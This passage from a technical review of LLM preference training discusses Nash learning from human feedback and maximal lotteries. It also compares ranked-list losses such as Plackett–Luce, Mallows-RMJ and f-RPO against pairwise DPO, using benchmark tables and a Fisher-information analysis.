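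Full personalisation avoids aggregation by giving each user a separate reward. Halpern and colleagues warn that it may reinforce people's existing views. Conitzer and colleagues add that some institutions, such as a national government, may need one system for everyone.

### Dropping the single ranking

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) estimates the probability that people prefer one output to another, without using a reward. It then searches for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Such a policy always exists if it can randomise among outputs, and social choice theorists call the resulting distribution a maximal lottery.

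The lottery gives each output a probability of one third in the three-rater cycle and always picks A for the panel of five. In the example with 23 voters, it gives A 27%, B 64% and C 9%, so the Borda winner, C, is the least likely answer.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They asked it for a favourite colour out of three and simulated 2,048 pairwise votes from populations like the two panels. On the panel of five, ordinary RLHF gave almost all the probability to the Borda winner, while the Nash-style method gave it to the majority's choice. When they removed the third colour, RLHF also switched to the majority's choice. On the cycle, the Nash-style method gave each colour about a third, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. The experiment shows that real training can produce the predicted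 outcomes, but it used only one prompt and three one-word answers. A strong penalty for moving away from the reference model would make all these outcomes less pronounced.

NLHF also has a better worst case for average utility than a reward fit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average a policy reaches, when utilities lie between 0 and 1 and raters follow Bradley–Terry with sharpness $\eta$. A higher $\eta$ means that raters more consistently pick the output they value more. For large $\eta$, the ratio for NLHF is at most about $\eta/2$, and no method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a lower ratio. According to Halpern and colleagues, the worst-case ratio for a reward fit is at least about $\eta$.

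The main objection to NLHF is that it can ignore minorities completely. Liu and colleagues prove that, without tied votes, its policy always produces the same output if and only if a Condorcet winner exists, so a 51% majority can be enough to determine that output. They are reassured that such winners become rare in long lists under their random model. But that result, too, assumes a fixed number of raters. With a large population and one clearly stronger output, one would expect a Condorcet winner.

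*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead aims for a policy that reflects the size of each group, with a parameter that moves it towards the majority's choice. The policy's ranking always matches the majorities only in the limit of this parameter, so there is a trade-off between proportionality and majority rule here as well.

In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) consider a different target, in which the model writes $k$ outputs and the user picks one. They prove that a suitable policy, sampled $k$ times independently, can produce an output at least as good as any competing single output with probability $k/(k+1)$, and that no method can guarantee more in general. The limit makes sense if tastes are random, because the competitor is then the favourite among the $k+1$ outputs with probability $1/(k+1)$.

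For the panel of five, showing both A and B gives every rater their first choice. For the cycle, if A and B are shown, only one rater in three prefers C to both. Sampling an NLHF policy several times doesn't help with the panel of five, because the policy produces A every time. Cai and Zheng therefore train the policy in a game with $k+1$ players, in which each player's output has to beat all the other players' outputs at once.

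These targets differ greatly from ordinary list training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the work on personalisation, Nash learning and maximal lotteries is not yet settled practice. The multi-output guarantee depends on users reading several answers and choosing well, or on a second model that predicts their choice.

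## Experiments comparing longer rankings with pairs

A policy trained on ranked lists can outperform one trained on pairs because it was trained on more outputs, because training compared more of those outputs with each other, or because the loss function was better. Most experiments change at least two of these at once.

Four recent studies include some version of the comparison between longer rankings and pairs. Tang and Feng tested their RCPO losses, Haldar and colleagues tested *f*-RPO, and Wu and colleagues tested the robust Plackett–Luce loss. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained models on groups of good and bad outputs, without ranking the outputs within either group.

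| | Models trained | Outputs per prompt | Source of the ranking | Pairs in the DPO baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Feng | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B (all instruction-tuned) | 5, from the model itself | Skywork reward model | Best against worst |
| Haldar and colleagues | Seven base models, 0.5 to 9 billion parameters | 5, from other models | Skywork reward model | Apparently all ten |
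| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3 and Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | 4, from UltraFeedback | GPT-4 scores | One chosen, one rejected |
| Leng and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 16 (8 for the largest model) | Skywork reward model | One random good–bad pair |

An automatic judge, not a human, ranked the training outputs in these experiments. The results show how well a policy learns from such rankings, but not how well people rank long lists.

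### What a longer list should add in theory

A simple case gives an idea of the gain to expect. Suppose that rankings follow Plackett–Luce, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the outputs in a list are independent draws with nearly equal rewards. The Fisher information that one list of $n$ outputs carries about the weights is then proportional to

$$n - h_n, \qquad h_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n,$$

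and the typical error of the estimate falls with the square root of the total information.

| Outputs per list | Pairs in the list | Information, relative to one pair | Information per output, relative to a pair | Error for the same number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 2.7 | 0.60 |

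A ranked list of four outputs contains six pairs but provides only as much information as 3.8 separate pairs, because the results within a list overlap. That is still nearly twice as much information per output as a pair provides. This ratio stays below four however long the list is, so for a given number of outputs, longer lists can at best halve the error.

Real lists should gain less, because a long list often contains some outputs that are clearly worse than others. A comparison in which one output has a 90% chance of being preferred carries only 36% as much information as an even one.

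The bound that Zhu and colleagues gave did not show that longer rankings improve sample efficiency. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from the rankings of vision-language models, Lee, Yi and Oh have since proved that they can, provided the observations are informative enough. In their experiments, however, splitting the same rankings into Bradley–Terry pairs was faster and gave better results than using the Plackett–Luce loss. The two findings are compatible because a loss on all pairs keeps most of the extra information in longer rankings.

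*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* also describes a result by Xu and Kankanhalli about preferences that are almost certain. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 1% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, A then beats C half the time. If A's win rate over B rises to 99.9%, its predicted win rate over C rises to 91%. Xu and Kankanhalli find that Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce are both sensitive to such small changes, but prove that Plackett–Luce on lists is less so. The problem could matter for rankings from a reward model, which returns the same order every time.

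### Different losses on the same outputs

The RCPO experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct come closest to separating the three effects. Tang and Feng sampled five outputs for each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on various parts of these rankings.

The experiments evaluated the trained models on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and a judge model decides whether the trained model's answer beats one from GPT-4-Turbo. Its length-controlled version adjusts the win rate for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical prompts and compares the answers with those of an older GPT-4. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge except in the last column.

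| Training | Outputs used | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 24.4% | 24.8% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| DPO, best against worst | 2 | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% |
| SimPO, best against worst | 2 | 38.8% | 44.2% | 33.5% | 27.2% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best against worst | 2 | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
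| DPO, all pairs from the top-2 ranking | 5 | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | |
| Plackett–Luce, single best | 5 | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Plackett–Luce, top 2 | 5 | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 24.9% |
| Mallows-RMJ, single best | 5 | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% | 25.4% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top 2 | 5 | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% |

The standard errors are about 1.7 points for the raw AlpacaEval rates and 0.3 for the length-controlled ones. The 95% intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points either way.

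Switching from DPO to the pairwise Mallows-RMJ loss, with the same two outputs per prompt, raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate by 8.5 points. This is two thirds of the top-2 Mallows loss's lead over DPO, so most of that lead doesn't require rankings of more than two outputs.

The comparison of DPO on all pairs with the Plackett–Luce top-2 loss also keeps the outputs fixed. A top-2 ranking of five outputs implies seven pairs, because the best output beats four others and the second-best beats three. DPO on these pairs scored nine points below Plackett–Luce on the raw measure and seven below on the length-controlled one. It also did worse than DPO on a single pair.

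The training procedure may explain this result, so it is weaker evidence against splitting rankings than it looks. Training on all pairs took 11.5 hours, compared with 1.5 for single pairs and 3.5 for the list losses, so the code probably treated the seven pairs as separate examples. Each of the two best outputs would then appear in four pairs, and this repetition may have caused overfitting, as it did for the InstructGPT reward model.

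The results of Haldar and colleagues support that explanation. They gave DPO and the Plackett–Luce loss the same number of updates. Their batch sizes imply that each update covered either 16 lists or 160 pairs, which is what 16 lists of five contain. DPO then came close to Plackett–Luce. The table gives Spearman's correlation with the correct order on 369 held-out lists, averaged over five runs:

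| Loss | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett–Luce | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| *f*-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| *f*-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

Plackett–Luce beat DPO on all three models, but DPO achieved 64 to 94% of Plackett–Luce's improvement. The gaps in average correlation, 0.005 to 0.014, are also small for a test on 369 lists. The average correlation of a policy that ordered lists of five at random would have a standard error of 0.026 on that many lists. Testing both losses on the same lists cancels some of this noise, but the published standard errors cover only variation between training runs.

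The two *f*-RPO losses did much better with the same lists, so the formula again mattered more than the change from pairs to lists. Haldar and colleagues also tried four other divergences on the smallest model. These scored only 0.093 to 0.105, all below Plackett–Luce and two below pairwise DPO. In LiPO's older experiments, Plackett–Luce also did no better than all pairs.

Haldar and colleagues also measured the quality of the text that the models wrote, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and each model's untrained version as the opponent. The figures are raw win rates on the AlpacaEval instructions:

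| Loss | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |
| Mallows-RMJ | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| *f*-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| *f*-RPO, total variation | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |

The opponents were weak because base models have not learned to follow instructions. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote an unrelated question. After Plackett–Luce training, it repeated the prompt and then a single token until it reached the length limit. Both *f*-RPO versions named the chihuahua, possibly because the *f*-RPO losses, unlike Plackett–Luce, don't depend only on differences between the outputs' implicit rewards.

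The comparison leaves out pairwise DPO, so it shows how the list losses compare with each other, but not whether lists beat pairs. It partly replicates one of Tang and Feng's results, since Mallows-RMJ beat Plackett–Luce on all four models.

### More outputs under the same loss

Tang and Feng varied the number of outputs, and how many of them the ranking puts in order, while keeping the Mallows-RMJ loss and Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

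| Outputs | Places ordered | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| 3 | Best only | 50.5% | 40.3% | 36.3% |
| 3 | All | 49.7% | 39.6% | 36.9% |
| 5 | Best only | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| 5 | Top 2 | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |
| 5 | Top 3 | 52.6% | 41.1% | 37.7% |
| 5 | All | 51.1% | 39.9% | 37.4% |

Using five outputs instead of two, with only the best one marked, adds 2.5 points to the raw AlpacaEval win rate, and also marking the second best adds another 1.8. Ranking more of the outputs doesn't raise either AlpacaEval score. The Arena-Hard score is highest when the top three are ranked, but the five-output scores on that benchmark all lie within 1.4 points of each other.

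The theory would suggest a larger effect, because under Plackett–Luce with nearly equal rewards, the top two places of five carry only 57% of the information in the full ranking. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker outputs is harder to judge and so adds noise. Their loss, Mallows-RMJ, could also be the reason, since it gives less weight to mistakes between neighbours lower in the ranking. With Plackett–Luce, they report only the single-best and top-2 versions, whose scores are almost equal.

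Haldar and colleagues found that, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Spearman's correlation and top-1 accuracy rose with the number of ranked outputs for both Plackett–Luce and the total variation loss. These metrics measure how well the policy recovers the order of five given texts, whereas AlpacaEval evaluates what the policy writes. Training on the lower places may well help a model order given texts but do little to improve its own writing.

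Tang and Feng also report that the top-2 Mallows loss, with about 40% of the training data, roughly matched DPO. Training takes about the same compute in both cases, because five outputs for 40% of the prompts is the same number of texts as two outputs for all of them. Using fewer prompts does reduce the amount of generation and scoring, since DPO's pairs are the best and worst of five outputs and so also require five samples per prompt. Part of the efficiency probably comes from the Mallows loss itself, which outperformed DPO on raw win rate even with pairs.

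Leng and colleagues used the largest lists in these studies, with 16 outputs each. They sampled the outputs from several models, put the eight with the highest rewards in one group and the eight with the lowest in another, and discarded the scores. Four different group losses all did better than DPO on a single pair, which suggests that extra outputs help even when they aren't ranked within each group. However, their main DPO baseline drew its pair at random from the two groups, which is a weaker baseline than pairing the best output with the worst.

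One of the four losses was the average DPO loss over all 64 pairs of a good and a bad output. It did well, although DPO on all pairs did badly in Tang and Feng's experiments. Leng and colleagues averaged the pairs within one update and compared only outputs from opposite ends of the reward scale. They also added a term that raises the likelihood of the good outputs, and gave DPO the same term. They found that training on groups could collapse without this term, which fits earlier evidence that DPO can make even the preferred output less likely.

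Large groups normally take a lot of memory, because the computer has to store the network's intermediate results for all the outputs until it has computed the gradient. Leng and colleagues avoid this with two passes. The first computes the implicit reward $g_i$ of every output without storing anything else, and from these the derivative of the loss for each output:

$$c_i = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g_i}.$$

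The second pass treats each $c_i$ as a constant and trains on $\sum_i c_i\, g_i$, a few outputs at a time. The gradient equals that of the original loss, but peak memory hardly depends on group size. The method would work equally well for Plackett–Luce, whose derivatives are easy to compute once the implicit rewards are known.

### Longer answers and a second judge

The list losses look better on the raw AlpacaEval results than on the other measures. The top-2 Mallows loss leads DPO by 12.8 points on the raw measure but by only 0.7 after correcting for length. The Plackett–Luce top-2 loss leads DPO by 7.5 points before the correction and trails it by 1.1 afterwards. SimPO, which trains on pairs, has the highest length-controlled rate.

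The models trained on lists therefore probably wrote longer answers, which the judge preferred. Longer answers can be better, so the correction for length may remove some real improvement. But these figures give a developer who cares about length little reason to choose a list loss over SimPO.

The results also depend on the judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on Arena-Hard, none of the list losses beat DPO. Their win rates ranged from 24.9% to 25.8%, against 25.9% for DPO, and the best method was the pairwise Mallows loss. This is the clearest null result for longer rankings in these studies, although the same trained models looked better when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge.

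Tang and Feng repeated part of the experiment on two other models. On Gemma-2-9B, the top-2 Mallows loss scored higher than DPO on raw AlpacaEval (59.8% to 56.1%) but lower after length control (55.6% to 58.0%). On Arena-Hard, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, it scored 51.0% and DPO scored 49.4%, with overlapping intervals. The Mistral-7B results are better evidence for the method. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval rate was 29.6%, compared with 23.3% for DPO and 26.3% for SimPO, but on Arena-Hard it only equalled DPO and scored lower than SimPO. Neither test included the pairwise Mallows loss, so the results don't separate the effect of using a list from the effect of using the Mallows loss.

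### Clean and corrupted rankings

Wu and colleagues compared DPO on one pair per prompt with Plackett–Luce on all four UltraFeedback outputs, so the two setups differ in the number of outputs, the number of comparisons and the loss. They also corrupted some of the training rankings, either by swapping the two neighbours with the closest scores ("near-tie" corruption) or by moving a lower-ranked output to first place ("top-rank" corruption). They did not corrupt the test rankings.

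Each cell gives Kendall's tau for DPO, for Plackett–Luce and for the robust version with $\rho = 0.05$, in that order:

| Model | Clean labels | Near-ties swapped in 40% of lists | Wrong winner in 40% of lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.239 / 0.251 / 0.249 | 0.206 / 0.225 / 0.266 | 0.199 / 0.214 / 0.232 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.298 / 0.288 / 0.276 | 0.266 / 0.268 / 0.274 | 0.244 / 0.243 / 0.251 |
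| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.333 / 0.390 / 0.380 | 0.365 / 0.368 / 0.370 | 0.138 / 0.341 / 0.356 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.316 / 0.362 / 0.347 | 0.291 / 0.348 / 0.356 | 0.302 / 0.321 / 0.329 |

With clean labels, the list loss was better by about 0.05 on both larger models, which is equivalent to ordering 2 to 3% more of the pairs correctly. On the two smallest models, it was better by about 0.01 on one and worse by about 0.01 on the other.

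Differences that small mean little here. Wu and colleagues report the clean-label result for the robust loss with $\rho = 0.1$ on Qwen3-0.6B as 0.284 in one place and 0.261 in another, and DPO on Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with 40% of near-ties swapped than with clean labels. Still, the robust correction had a consistent effect, lowering tau slightly on all four models when the labels were clean and raising it in all eight corrupted settings.

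Lists have a clear advantage when the top label is wrong. If a lower-ranked output moves to first place, DPO's pair has the wrong chosen output, but the other three outputs in the list are still in the right order. When Wu and colleagues corrupted every training list in this way, tau on Qwen3-8B fell to 0.039 for DPO, 0.103 for Plackett–Luce and 0.146 for the robust loss.

Better recovery of the order did not carry over to the original RewardBench, a wider test. With Qwen3-0.6B, DPO averaged 61.1% and Plackett–Luce 61.2%. With Qwen3-8B, DPO averaged 60.9% and Plackett–Luce 62.0%.

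### Lists generated during training

In a second set of experiments, Wu and colleagues had the policy generate two or four outputs per prompt during training, and ranked them with a fixed reward model. With two outputs and no robust correction, the method is SAIL, an existing pairwise method. Here only the number of outputs changes, not the loss. The reward-model columns show how often the reward model scored the trained policy's output higher than the reference model's. The GPT-4 columns show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's output to the dataset's chosen output.

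| Outputs | ρ | Qwen3-0.6B, reward model | Qwen3-0.6B, GPT-4 | Qwen3-8B, reward model | Qwen3-8B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 61.7% | 7.8% | 67.2% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 61.7% | 5.9% | 65.6% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 62.9% | 10.2% | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 64.1% | 10.5% | 65.2% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 56.2% | 7.1% | 69.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 61.7% | 9.4% | 71.9% | 28.9% |

Four outputs were no better than two on any of these measures without the correction, but did better in six of the eight comparisons with it. Wu and colleagues explain that the reward model has to make finer distinctions to rank a longer list, that it often gets these wrong, and that the correction limits the effect of these errors.

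The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 256 prompts, which would give most of these win rates a standard error of about three percentage points. Most of the differences between two and four outputs are smaller than that. The correction also helped in several two-output runs, so its benefit is not limited to longer lists.

Results are more favourable to longer rankings when a test checks the answers. Leng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, grouped its samples into correct and incorrect ones, and again found that groups beat single pairs. Liu and colleagues also used GraphDPO to train models on checkable tasks, and it beat pairwise DPO. Checking correctness doesn't require fine distinctions, so adding outputs doesn't make the labels less reliable.

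### What rankings cost human raters

Ranking a list of outputs saves human raters reading, as it did for InstructGPT. It also takes fewer decisions than judging every pair. An efficient sort that compares two outputs at a time needs at most five comparisons for four outputs, which form six pairs, and at most 19 for nine outputs, which form 36.

These savings can disappear if people judge long lists less carefully. If the cost of rating depends on the number of outputs read, a list of four gives 1.9 times as much information as pairs for the same cost. Suppose, as a rough model, that tiredness or haste makes every reward difference look smaller by the same factor. Information falls with the square of that factor, so the advantage is gone once differences look 28% smaller. At that point, a rater who would pick the better of two outputs 73% of the time in a separate pair would order them correctly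 67% of the time within the list.

To find out whether real raters lose that much, an experiment would need to give the same people the same outputs as pairs and as lists, and record both time and agreement. Tang and Feng warn that filling many places in a ranking burdens annotators, and recommend asking for only the best one or two from a short list. Their results support that advice for a reward model's rankings, but they did not test human rankings.

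Developers can also reduce the amount of ranking needed by choosing carefully which outputs to show. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) study how to learn a Plackett–Luce model from a limited number of short rankings. They use a D-optimal design to choose which sets of outputs to rank. This design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which makes the region of uncertainty around the estimate as small as possible. A pool of 100 outputs contains 3.9 million different sets of four, so their algorithm searches only a random sample of the sets at each step.
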